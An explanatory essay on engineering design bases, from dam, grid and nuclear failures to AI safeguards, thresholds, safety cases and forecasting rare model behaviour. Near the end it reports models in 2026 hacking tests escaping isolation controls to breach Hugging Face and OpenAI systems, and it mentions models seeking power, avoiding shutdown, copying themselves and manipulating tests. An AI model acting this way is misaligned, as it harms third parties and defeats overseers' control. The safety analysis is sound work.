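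Repairs alone would probably not have saved the dams, because they would not have enlarged the spillways. Better maintenance might have delayed the collapse or made it less sudden, which would have mattered a great deal to a city a kilometre away. Hebrew University of Jerusalem's *How the failure of two dams amplified the Derna Flood tragedy* (2025) attributes a nearly twentyfold increase in destruction to the dam failures and to flawed risk assessment and communication. The storm exceeded the dams' capacity, but such a low capacity was itself a design fault. Fifty years of rainfall data can give a reasonable estimate of a flood that comes every few decades, so the short record does little to excuse the design.

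### The Texas grid in February 2021

Most of Texas is on its own power grid, which has few connections to neighbouring grids and so has to cover almost all of its own shortages. Before the winter of 2020–21, the grid operator, ERCOT, published an extreme scenario based on the cold weather of 2011. It assumed peak demand of about 67,200 megawatts and plant outages of about 14,000 megawatts.

In mid-February, demand would have reached about 76,800 megawatts if ERCOT had not cut customers off. An inquiry by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation found that an average of 34,000 megawatts of generation was unavailable for more than two days. ERCOT disconnected up to 20,000 megawatts of demand, and the state later attributed 246 deaths to the storm.

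Demand was about 9,600 megawatts above the scenario and lost generation was about 20,000 megawatts above it, so roughly two thirds of the unexpected shortfall came from lost generation. The split is approximate because the two outage figures do not cover exactly the same plants.

Texas had enough weather records to expect such cold. *How unprecedented was the February 2021 Texas cold snap?* (Doss-Gollin et al., 2021) estimated how much heating each person would have needed in earlier cold spells. December 1989 was more severe than February 2021, and cold spells in 1951 and 1983 were nearly as bad. These are four comparable events in about 70 years, or one every 18 years. ERCOT used 2011 as its extreme case, which left out worse winters that many of its engineers could remember.

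A colder scenario would have improved the demand forecast, but it would not by itself have kept the power plants running. The federal inquiry found that 81% of the outages caused by freezing happened at temperatures above the generators' stated design limits. Wind and freezing rain may explain some of these failures, since they can freeze equipment at temperatures it would survive in still, dry air. Federal investigators had recommended better protection against cold after the 2011 blackouts, but Texas had not made it compulsory.

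The losses were also linked, because the same cold froze equipment at many plants and reduced the supply of natural gas. Some gas facilities stopped when they lost electricity. A planner who treats plant failures as largely independent will underestimate the chance of losing 34,000 megawatts at once.

### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

In a recent exceedance, power grids failed in a way that their defences largely did not cover. On 28 April 2025 the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed within about half a minute of the first large generator losses. In a factual report that October, ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, identified a cascade of excess voltage, which had never before caused a major blackout in Europe.

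Generators disconnect when the voltage gets too high, to avoid damage. Some of those that disconnected had been helping to hold the voltage down, so it rose further and more generators disconnected. The automatic defences responded to the falling frequency that results from a shortage of power by cutting off customers. This is the right remedy for a shortage, but it also reduces the load on the lines and can raise the voltage further.

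Earlier blackouts could not have shown how often this would happen, because none had started this way. However, engineers understood excess voltage and had rules for controlling it. Operators control voltage by adjusting a component of electricity called reactive power. The Spanish government's investigation, published in June 2025, concluded that several power stations had absorbed less reactive power than the rules required. It also found that some generators had disconnected before the voltage reached the permitted limit. As in Texas, equipment did not withstand conditions that it was supposed to.

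### When a longer record would not have helped

The short-record explanation fits the Ahr flood best and also fits the Dutch flood of 1953, although a usable extrapolation was published in 1939. In both countries, and in Texas, the information existed before the disaster. The practical problem was that no rule required the designers or planners to use it.

Longer records would have helped much less with the canal walls in New Orleans, the frozen generators in Texas or the spillways at Derna. Suppose a flood wall is designed for the 1,000-year flood but has a 5% chance of a hidden defect that would make it fail in a 50-year flood. Its yearly chance of failure is 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.02, or about 1 in 510, so the possible defect nearly doubles the risk. Raising the wall to the 10,000-year level without finding the defect reduces the risk only to about 1 in 910. Keeping the wall at its original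 height but checking the foundations and repairing any defect reduces the risk to 1 in 1,000.

Investigators can separate the effect of an extreme event from that of poor design or maintenance only if they know the load at the moment of failure. In New Orleans they could compare the water level in the canals with the design level. On the Ahr the flood destroyed three gauges, and at Derna even the rainfall is uncertain. Without this evidence, an owner can easily blame an unprecedented event for a failure that was partly due to poor design or maintenance.

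Since 2017, Dutch legal standards have limited the yearly probability of flooding, whereas the law previously treated high water as the only danger. The standards also cover floods from dikes that slide or leak while the water is still below the design level.

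## Providing for events beyond the design basis

Since 2011, nuclear regulators have required plants to keep the design basis up to date and to prepare for events that exceed it. An operator first revises the design event, then works out how much more severe an event the plant could withstand, and then adds backups for the equipment that would fail. Dam and coastal engineers also decide where a structure should give way, and plan how to get people out of the water's path.

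### Revising the design basis

The IAEA recommends a periodic safety review of each nuclear plant about every ten years, in which the operator compares the plant and its site hazards with current knowledge. European Union law has required such reviews since 2014. That year WENRA, the association of western European nuclear regulators, set a common target for natural hazards, which requires a design event with a yearly probability of no more than 1 in 10,000. If operators cannot calculate that probability with reasonable certainty, they must choose an event that gives equivalent safety and justify the choice. They must also check that the design event exceeds the largest events on record by a sufficient margin, which guards against a fitted curve that contradicts the historical evidence.

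Reviews at fixed dates can be slow to pick up new evidence. If reviews take place every ten years, a new finding will wait five years on average for the next one. If the review then takes two years and construction four, a plant with a 1 in 1,000 yearly risk of flooding has a 1.1% chance of flooding before the work is finished. Starting the review at once would reduce this to 0.6%. Regulators therefore also order reviews after accidents or new research. In March 2012 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) told all American operators to re-evaluate their flood and earthquake hazards with present-day methods. The NRC has no general requirement for ten-yearly reviews, although a draft of its Part 53 included a programme in which operators would routinely assess changes in a plant's hazards.

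Regulators' power to impose new safety requirements on existing plants differs between countries. In the United States, the NRC must generally show that a requirement would increase safety substantially and enough to justify its cost, unless the plant needs it for adequate protection. In Japan, a 2012 law lets the regulator apply new standards to existing plants, which may not run until they comply.

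Japan's new regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), brought its standards into force in July 2013. The design tsunami must exceed the heights inferred from historical records and tsunami deposits. Operators must treat a fault as active if it may have moved in the past 120,000 to 130,000 years, and look back 400,000 years where the evidence is unclear. They must also prepare for volcanic ash, tornadoes and forest fires, and install equipment for responding to a core meltdown, including mobile generators and pumps. In November 2024 the NRA refused a restart for the first time, at Tsuruga 2, because the operator could not rule out an active fault beneath the reactor. TEPCO had treated similar uncertainty about the trench off Fukushima as a reason to wait in 2008.

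In 2023 Kyodo News put the cost of the standards to Japanese power companies at more than 6 trillion yen, a little under half of the 13 trillion yen TEPCO lost in the accident. If this spending protects 30 reactors for 30 years and prevents every major accident, the yearly risk without it would have to be about 1 in 2,000 per reactor for avoided losses of that size to cover the cost. That risk is plausible for a badly sited coastal plant but high for a whole fleet, so the case for the spending also depends on harm to the public that TEPCO's accounts leave out, and on the value of being allowed to restart reactors.

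### The Hamaoka ground-motion data

A revised design basis is reliable only if the operator's calculations are. The Hamaoka plant, about 200 kilometres west of Tokyo, stands where seismologists expect a great Nankai Trough earthquake. Its owner, Chubu Electric, applied in 2014 to restart Unit 4 and in 2015 to restart Unit 3. In September 2023 the NRA broadly approved the company's figure for maximum ground motion, 1,200 gal (about 1.2 g). In January 2026 the company admitted that it might have underestimated the shaking, and an outside committee confirmed misconduct that September.

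Chubu Electric had told the NRA that it simulated 20 random sets of seismic waves for each case and used the set closest to their average as the representative wave. Kamisawa (2026), in *Origin and Motivation of Data Fabrication of Design Basis Seismic Ground Motion*, an article for the anti-nuclear organisation CNIC, describes the two methods the company actually used. From 2012 at the latest, staff had new batches of 20 generated until one produced a representative wave close to what they wanted. From about 2018, they also picked the wave first and then chose 19 others whose average was close to it. They began using the second method after the NRA asked the company to assume that a nearby fault broke closer to the surface, at a depth of 5 kilometres instead of 8.

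An idealised example shows how far such selection can lower the result. Suppose the strength of the simulated waves varies by about 30% around a typical value. An unselected batch of 20 waves gives a representative wave within about 15% of that value 95% of the time. Making 50 batches, or 1,000 waves, and keeping the lowest result typically gives a figure about 15% too low. Assembling a batch from the weakest 20 of the 1,000 waves can give a figure about half the typical value, and the batch will still pass a check that the chosen wave is the one closest to the batch's average.

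NEI Magazine reports that the company asked a contractor to select favourable data from more than 1,000 data points, and in some cases from nearly 30,000. The NRA also found that, after its hearings began in May 2025, staff collected or rewrote data for 69 of the 225 data sets under investigation. Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026) reports that the outside committee concluded that at least 208 of the 225 assessments involved improper practices such as false explanations and concealment.

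Nobody has established why the practice began. *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reports the committee's finding that staff felt pressured by senior managers over delays to the restart. One unnamed source told Kyodo that the practice may have started earlier, after a 2009 earthquake shook Unit 5 beyond some of its design limits (*2009 quake may have prompted data rigging by central Japan nuclear operator*, nuclear-news, 2026). Kamisawa guesses the aim was to keep the results near 1,200 gal.

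The NRA had reviewed the application for years without noticing the problem. Managers dismissed internal warnings in 2019 and 2021, and the regulator learned of it only from a whistleblower in February 2025, according to RTHK (2026). Kamisawa argues that the NRA should at least have checked the underlying data. That would probably have exposed the first method by revealing the discarded batches, if the company had kept and disclosed them. A stronger check would be for the regulator to generate some of the waves itself.

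Chubu Electric withdrew both applications in September 2026, and its president and chairman resigned. The company intends to apply again after reforming itself, according to ABC News' *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data* (2026). On 26 November it submitted an improvement plan to the industry minister and announced disciplinary action against seven former executives (*Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal*, 2026).

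### Raising the load until something fails

In a stress test, analysts make the design event worse until the plant loses a vital function. For the generator room in the earlier example, they would raise the water from the design height of 6.1 metres until it came through the entrance at 10 metres, which gives a margin of 3.9 metres. They would then consider the effect of sealing the entrance. If the next opening is an air intake at 11.5 metres, the seal adds 1.5 metres of protection, and the intake becomes the new cliff edge.

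The European Union ordered such tests for all its nuclear plants in 2011, and Switzerland and Ukraine joined. Operators had to estimate how large an earthquake or flood would make severe fuel damage unavoidable. They also had to assume a total loss of electricity and of cooling water, however unlikely, and calculate how much time the staff would have to respond. National regulators reviewed the answers, and teams from other countries then reviewed the regulators' reports.

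In October 2012 the European Commission reported that 54 of 145 reactors had not met the current standard of using a 10,000-year event to calculate earthquake risk, and that 62 had not met it for flood risk. At 81 reactors, operators had not stored severe-accident equipment where it would survive a disaster. The Commission estimated that improvements would cost 30 to 200 million euros per reactor.

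These results came from desk studies that operators had about five months to complete. Analysts can miss a cable duct or an unsealed pipe, such as the channel that let water into Onagawa's basement in 2011. But errors in the hazard estimate affect a stress test less than they affect a design height, because the height at which water enters a building does not depend on how often floods occur.

### Design extension conditions and independent backups

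The IAEA's current design requirements use the term "design extension conditions" for accidents that are more severe than design-basis accidents, or involve additional failures, but that designers must still consider. In one group, the fuel is not significantly damaged, as in a station blackout that operators bring under control. In the other, the core melts, and the aim is to keep the containment intact. Designers must show that releases of radioactive material stay within acceptable limits, but they may use realistic assumptions instead of the pessimistic ones they normally use for design-basis accidents.

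For natural hazards, the IAEA separately requires that equipment ultimately needed to prevent an early or large release have a margin against hazards greater than those used for the design. This directs the extra protection to a small set of equipment. France took this approach after 2011 with a "hardened core" of systems built to survive more extreme events than the rest of the plant. These systems include an additional diesel generator for every reactor.

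An added generator helps most if it does not share the weaknesses of the existing ones. Suppose each of two identical generators has a 5% chance of failing in an emergency, and a tenth of those failures have a cause that disables every generator of that type. Both then fail in about one in 140 emergencies. With a third identical generator, all three still fail in about one in 200. If the third instead has a different design and stands on higher ground, like the one that survived at Fukushima Daiichi, all three fail in about one in 2,800, assuming the third also fails 5% of the time and its failures are independent of the others.

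### Portable equipment and the 2019 dispute

American operators relied more on portable equipment. In March 2012 the NRC ordered every plant to prepare for losing all alternating current and normal access to cooling water at the same time. The industry's strategy, called FLEX, has three phases. Staff first use installed equipment such as batteries and steam-driven pumps. They then connect portable pumps and generators stored on site. Finally, more equipment arrives from depots in Memphis and Phoenix, normally within 24 hours.

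The NRC made these arrangements a general requirement in 10 CFR 50.155. The notice of the final rule, *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events*, describes it as extending the 2012 orders to all plants. Operators must be able to maintain or restore cooling of the reactor core and spent fuel, protect the containment, and keep doing so indefinitely with outside help. They must give the equipment reasonable protection, but only against natural events no larger than those in the plant's original design basis.

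That last condition was in dispute. A 2016 draft by NRC staff would have required protection against the re-evaluated hazards where these were larger. Power Magazine's *NRC Greenlights Final Rule Governing Nuclear Plant Mitigation of Severe Events* reports that the commissioners approved the rule by three votes to two on 24 January 2019, but removed this requirement. NRC's *MBDBE final rule Regulatory Analysis* records that they also removed the requirement for drills, although the guidance kept drills as an acceptable way to comply.

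The vote followed party lines. The Republican majority called the rule the culmination of nearly eight years of safety work, while the two Democrats, Jeff Baran and Stephen Burns, argued that it left out key elements (Exchange Monitor's *Divided NRC Approves Post-Fukushima Nuclear Safety Rule*). The majority preferred to address the new hazard estimates plant by plant, under the existing test for imposing new requirements.

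The dissenters had the better argument about what the equipment is for. If a plant's design flood is 5 metres and the re-evaluated flood is 7 metres, a store room that floods at 5.5 metres complies with the rule, but a 7-metre flood could disable the plant and its portable backups together. Such gaps were common. In 2019 Bloomberg counted 54 American plants whose design did not cover their current flood risk. The practical effect was smaller than that count suggests, because most operators had already assessed whether their FLEX strategies would work under the new hazards. But the rule does not require them to keep that protection or to extend it when estimates rise again.

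No US plant is known to have needed the whole FLEX strategy in a real disaster, so the best evidence comes from Fukushima Daiichi. Improvised pumping there came too late to save Unit 1's core, and explosions then wrecked hoses and cables. The Carnegie Endowment concluded that emergency measures have a realistic chance of working only if staff prepare them in advance, practise them extensively and need nothing from outside the site. FLEX is prepared in advance and, in its second phase, needs nothing from outside the site, but removing the requirement for drills made practice depend more on guidance and on the operators.

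Portable equipment is relatively cheap. The American nuclear industry puts its total spending after Fukushima at more than 4 billion dollars, or roughly 40 million per reactor, including improvements other than portable equipment. Kyodo's figure for Japan comes to about 1.5 billion dollars per reactor if divided among 30 reactors. The two figures cover different levels of protection, because the Japanese work includes sea walls and stronger buildings.

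### The American rewrite since 2025

On 23 May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC, through Executive Order 14300, to rewrite its regulations within 18 months. For beyond-design-basis rules, the order has so far led mainly to proposals. 10 CFR 50.155 was still in force on 10 July 2026, according to eCFR's *Mitigation of beyond-design-basis events*.

The largest proposal, NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, appeared in July 2026. It would define "design basis event" and "beyond design basis event" in the main reactor rules, and draft guidance would set numerical thresholds for deciding which category an event belongs to. Applicants could also depart without a formal exemption from the *General Design Criteria*, which include the 1960s rule on allowing for short records. The NRC estimates that the package would save $1.86 billion. Its chairman, Ho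 Nieh, said the proposal removes "rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism" (Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026)).

Explicit thresholds would make decisions more consistent, but they suit natural hazards less well than equipment failures, for which operators have decades of data. In the earlier example of a 6.6-metre wall, the yearly probability of a higher flood ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 186, depending on the assumed shape parameter. An applicant's choice of model could therefore move the same flood from one category to the other.

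The proposal would also let operators change some methods of safety analysis without prior NRC review if the NRC had approved their programme for checking models. This could help operators adopt better methods sooner. But at Hamaoka, the regulator accepted a reasonable procedure that the company did not follow, so approval would need to be backed by inspections of the data behind individual results.

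According to *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026), a second proposal, in September, would apply a more graded approach to earthquake design and change how the NRC imposes new requirements on existing plants. The latter change could matter more for existing reactors because it affects whether new evidence about a hazard leads to new protection.

The NRC has finished some other parts of the rewrite. In October it completed a rule that lets applicants reuse test data from government reactor programmes, which gHale (2026) calls the first major change to reactor regulations under the order in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d*. In November it announced a rule that focuses its independent safety committee on novel designs and safety-significant issues (Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026)).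 The NRC had also scheduled the end of a rule that makes designers of new reactors assess the impact of a large aircraft, an explicitly beyond-design-basis event. Its March schedule, *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*, lists this change as a final rule for April 2026.

### Choosing where to fail

Engineers can limit the damage from an event beyond the design basis by deciding which part of a structure gives way first. The simplest device is a dam's spillway, a channel that carries excess water away before the water flows over the top. For rarer floods, some dams have a fuse plug, a stretch of erodible embankment lower than the main crest. When water reaches the plug, it washes out down to a hard base and opens a much larger channel. The valley below still floods seriously, but far less than if the whole dam failed, as both dams above Derna did.

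River engineers apply the same idea to land. On 2 May 2011 the US Army Corps of Engineers blew up part of a levee at Birds Point, Missouri, to lower the water threatening Cairo, Illinois. The river flooded about 530 square kilometres of farmland and around 100 homes, and the level at Cairo fell. The government had bought the right to flood this land decades earlier, but Missouri still went to court to stop the operation. Officials who have to give such an order may hesitate until it is too late. A fuse plug avoids this problem because the water opens it.

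Nuclear plants have a comparable device, the containment vent, which releases some radioactive gas so that rising pressure does not break the containment. At Fukushima Daiichi's Unit 1, workers had no electricity and did not manage to vent until almost 23 hours after the tsunami. Japan's 2013 standards require reactors of that type to have filtered vents, which trap much of the radioactive material so that venting does less harm.

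### Two levels of tsunami defence

After 2011 the Japanese government adopted two design tsunamis for ordinary coasts. Level 1 is a tsunami that recurs every few decades to about 150 years, and sea walls must keep it out. Level 2 is the largest tsunami that experts consider possible, and typically recurs every several hundred to a thousand years or more. Walls need not stop it, so towns must save lives through evacuation, high ground and restrictions on building. A law of December 2011 requires prefectures to map the area a Level 2 tsunami would flood, and lets them restrict the building of hospitals and homes in the most dangerous parts.

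Walls against the larger tsunami would cost too much along thousands of kilometres of coast, and would cut fishing towns off from the sea. Even the smaller walls are expensive. Reuters reported in 2018 that Japan had built some 395 kilometres of them since the disaster for about 1.35 trillion yen. If a wall stops everything up to the 150-year tsunami, there is a 28% chance that water will come over it within 50 years.

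The walls must therefore be built to fail slowly. In 2011, water pouring over many sea walls washed away the ground behind them, and they collapsed. New designs armour the landward side so that an overtopped wall keeps holding back part of the water. The breakwater at Kamaishi gave some protection even though the tsunami wrecked it. Japan's Port and Airport Research Institute calculated that it reduced the tsunami's height at the shore from 13.7 to about 8 metres and delayed the flooding of the town by six minutes.

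Six minutes help only if people use them to evacuate. Almost all of Kamaishi's nearly 3,000 schoolchildren survived, many because they had practised running to high ground and kept climbing when the first refuge looked unsafe. At Okawa Elementary School in Ishinomaki, which the official hazard map placed outside the flooded area, 74 children died after waiting in the playground for most of the available time. The map had become a design basis for evacuation, and it had the same weakness as the design basis for sea walls.

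Evacuation also causes harm. Fukushima Prefecture attributes more than 2,300 deaths to the strain of the disaster and displacement. Some of the dead were hospital patients who were moved without proper care. A nuclear operator therefore cannot treat evacuation as a harmless substitute for protecting the plant.

### New limits and the lack of a natural end

Critics object that each of these measures creates another fixed limit. The American storage rule is the clearest example, because it ties equipment for beyond-design-basis events to the design basis itself. Nourbakhsh's *Dealing with Beyond-Design-Basis Accidents in Nuclear Safety Decisions* proposes an extended design basis for the more frequent severe accidents, and cost-benefit tests to control the total risk. This new category would also need a boundary, and operators would have an incentive to argue that an accident that is expensive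 to prepare for lies just beyond it.

The objection is weaker against rules that assume a loss of function. A plant that must survive three days without grid power, generators or seawater pumps is better prepared for a tsunami, a fire or an accident that nobody has thought of, and the analyst does not need to know how often each occurs. The three-day limit remains, but unlike a 10,000-year flood height, operators can test it with a drill.

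A second objection is that designing for the worst case never ends, because engineers can always imagine a larger wave. Expected losses provide a rough stopping point. If a disaster would cause 13 trillion yen in losses, reducing its yearly probability from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 saves an average of about 12 billion yen a year. The next tenfold reduction saves about 1.2 billion, and the one after that about 0.12 billion. Even where the first reduction justifies building a wall, the third will rarely justify raising it.

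The calculation helps less when the starting probability is uncertain by a factor of ten or more, as it often is for natural hazards. An operator can then begin with cheap measures that protect against many hazards, such as watertight doors, a generator on a hill and regular drills. A sea wall costs far more and protects only against water from the sea, so the operator needs better evidence about the height and frequency of tsunamis before building one.

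## What AI safeguards are designed to withstand

Companies that develop advanced AI also state in advance what some of their safeguards must withstand, usually an attacker with certain skills and resources or an AI model with certain abilities. Their threat models describe who or what could cause serious harm, and how. They then set capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability at which their policies require stronger safeguards. Some also write safety cases, which are arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Together these documents serve much the same purpose as a design basis, although developers rarely express in numbers what the safeguards must withstand.

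### Thresholds and the attackers they assume

Anthropic, the company behind Claude, sets one threshold in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) at models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, acquire and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. For these models, Anthropic screens for dangerous content with classifiers and limits who may bypass them. It also pays outsiders to look for ways around the classifiers and protects the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft.

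A second threshold concerns new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, and the assumed attacker is much stronger. Anthropic's example is a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. The company recommends that every developer whose models reach this threshold have safeguards that such a team would be unlikely to defeat, but it does not promise to meet this standard regardless of what competitors do. It says it cannot make guarantees even against the weaker attacker, because attackers keep adapting.

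The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI does not release a High model until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, and it requires such safeguards for a Critical model during development too. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, Astra was the first model to reach this level.

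Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Under the September 2025 version of its framework, a model reached the first level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it would help people with low to medium resources enough to cause additional harm on a severe scale. A year later, Google added lower, tracked levels for these weapons and for misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend (Rijo, 2026, *Google raises security to level 2+*). Google assessed Argon against both sets of levels in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), and at first withheld the model from the general public (AFP, 2026, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*). Restricting access exposes the safeguards to fewer attempts at misuse but does not strengthen them.

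These thresholds resemble a deterministic design basis because they specify a credible attacker or ability but not a probability of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares them with risk thresholds, which directly limit the probability and severity of harm. US aviation rules, for example, allow failures that would prevent a safe landing no more than once in a billion flight hours. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds better in principle but find current estimates of AI risk too unreliable to base decisions on. They recommend that developers use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. They warn that a numerical limit can encourage artificially low estimates. The selected seismic waves at Hamaoka illustrate this danger.

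Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold is harder than reading a tide gauge. Another of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that accelerates AI research. It can be met if the company observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the earlier rate, and automation is plausibly a major cause. If computing power and better algorithms together normally bring a ninefold improvement in a year, doubling the rate means an 81-fold improvement in the same time.

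On 10 November 2026, Anthropic declared this threshold met based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones (Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). Days earlier, METR, an independent evaluator, had published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. A threshold that includes expectations can trigger safeguards before a dangerous ability exists, if the forecasts are good.

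### Safety cases and their stated limits

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts: the objective the system must meet, the arguments that it does so, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. In the paper's illustrative example, the objective is a yearly probability below 1 in 10 million of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. The developer argues that the model is not capable enough to cause such harm. The scope includes a buffer for some further training and for a year of expected improvement from better prompts and supporting software. If the model improves beyond this buffer, the developer must write a new case.

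No record of safe operation could show by itself that such an objective is met, since 95% confidence would take about 30 million years without an event. A safety case therefore has to rely mostly on argument. Critics of safety cases in other industries say these cases can create false assurance, because an adequate one is very hard to write or review.

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* supported its assessment of misaligned models with eight main claims, including that strong hidden abilities are unlikely and that the threat modelling is sufficient. The claim about threat modelling could be wrong in the same way as a tsunami study that leaves out a fault, because a route to harm that nobody listed adds nothing to the estimated risk. Among other limitations, Anthropic acknowledges that abilities might change suddenly with scale and that models might recognise tests more often than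 it believes.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of ability.

Independent checks are also less developed than in the nuclear industry. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from GovAI, describes the company's Risk Reports as valuable for transparency but still largely reliant on self-reporting. Anthropic's policy guarantees an outside review only when a report covers a model past the AI research threshold and leaves out important information, or when the trust that helps govern the company asks for one.

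### What a run of safe tests can establish

Suppose a developer tests a safeguard 3,000 times and it never fails. If the trials are independent and each has the same probability of failure, p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^3000. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000), or about 1 in 1,000

For any large number of trials without a failure, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. Popular AI systems handle so many requests that a low limit can still allow a great many failures:

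| Independent trials without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 100 million similar uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 1 million |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 |

The true rate may be far below the limit, or even zero, but the test record cannot establish that.

Test prompts are often variations on a few ideas, which makes it less safe to assume that the trials are independent. If the 3,000 trials consisted of 100 versions each of 30 attacks, and all versions of an attack succeeded or failed together, the developer would have only 30 independent trials. The upper limit would then be 9.5%, almost 100 times the limit for 3,000 independent trials.

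The calculation also assumes that conditions stay the same after the tests. Suppose 1 in 10,000 test queries is of a kind that defeats the safeguard half the time. The overall failure rate is then 1 in 20,000, and 3,000 tests have an 86% chance of finding no failure. If attackers later discover this kind of query and use it until it makes up 1 in 100 requests, the failure rate rises to 1 in 200, or 500,000 failures in 100 million uses. This is five times the number the test result seemed to allow.

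Conditions can also change because of the model itself. Anthropic notes in its policy that AI may become increasingly able to detect and manipulate testing, which would make behaviour in tests a poor sample of behaviour in use. Changing a safeguard after finding a failure also restarts the count of trials, strictly speaking, because the earlier trials tested a different safeguard.

Developers can partly compensate by making tests harsher than ordinary use. Professional testers try to make the safeguard fail and most users do not, so the limit from such tests may be too pessimistic for everyday requests. It may still be too optimistic for the strongest attackers. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company may one day have to stop attackers more sophisticated than any it can simulate by paying outsiders to attack its classifiers. In October 2026 it reported reaching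 its goal of building an automated system at least as good as all of those outsiders together at finding jailbreaks, which are inputs that get around a model's safeguards. That system provides a harder test, but nobody knows how it compares with a hostile state.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

Counting failures wastes information, because a query the model refuses once may succeed on another attempt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead estimated each query's elicitation probability, the chance that an answer to it shows the behaviour being studied. They did so by putting the same query to the model many times or, with less computation, by calculating how likely the model was to produce one particular harmful answer.

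They then used extreme value theory, as hydrologists do for floods, to estimate the elicitation probability of the worst query in a much larger set. They converted each probability p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. If the highest scores have a Gumbel-type tail, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls along a straight line. The score that one query in n exceeds is then given by:

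ln(1/n) = aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fitted a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set and extended the line. Suppose the top 1 in 100 queries have an elicitation probability of at least 1 in a million, and the top 1 in 1,000 have at least 1 in 10,000. −ln p then falls from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of 1.5. On a straight line, each further tenfold increase in queries divides −ln p by 1.5 again. Two more such increases bring it to 4.1, so the worst of 100,000 queries would produce the behaviour about 1.7% of the time.

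To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and ran them on Claude models from 2024. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. This rose to 86% when they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000.

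The forecasts' average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the remaining 28% were wrong by a typical factor of more than 3,000. But only 34% of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a log-normal distribution to all the test queries. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give a developer false confidence.

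The researchers also forecast how often a model would choose to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere, depending on its instructions. Their forecasts of the highest probability of such a choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points, and by 14 points in the cases that matter most, where no instructions in the test set had made the bad choice more likely than not. The model was answering multiple-choice questions, and it may behave differently in a real task.

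A large service can also produce a harmful answer even if no single query is especially risky. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing one, the chance of at least one is 63%. Jones and colleagues forecast this combined risk for up to 500,000 queries. With 1,000 test queries, their forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average, compared with about 300 for a log-normal method.

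Their experiments extrapolated over three orders of magnitude at most, but going from 1,000 tests to a billion requests would take six. The experiments also used the same kind of query throughout, so the results do not cover attackers who adapt or users who find new applications. The method assumes the form of the tail, much as engineers did when they fixed the shape parameter at 0, and ten points are little data for checking that assumption. Jones and colleagues suggest applying the method to live traffic, where developers could update the forecast as queries change.

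### Safeguards and assumptions that failed in 2026

When a safeguard fails, the remedy depends on whether it was designed to withstand what it faced. In New Orleans, the canal walls failed with water below their design level, while the surge at the eastern levees exceeded theirs. Similarly, if a person with an undergraduate science degree gets past the classifiers that Anthropic uses at its first weapons threshold, the classifiers have failed against an attacker they were designed to stop, and they need repair. A state intelligence agency is a stronger attacker than they were designed for. If one got past them, Anthropic would have to decide whether to design for stronger attackers, even if the classifiers had worked as intended.

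In the best-known incident of 2026, both the safeguards and the assumptions behind them failed. During internal tests of their hacking ability, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models were running with reduced safeguards so that the tests could measure the full risk. Nobody had told the models to target Hugging Face. They got past controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

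OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. According to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). That underestimate had kept the monitoring switched off, so this was a case of an exceeded assumption rather than a failure of the monitoring itself.

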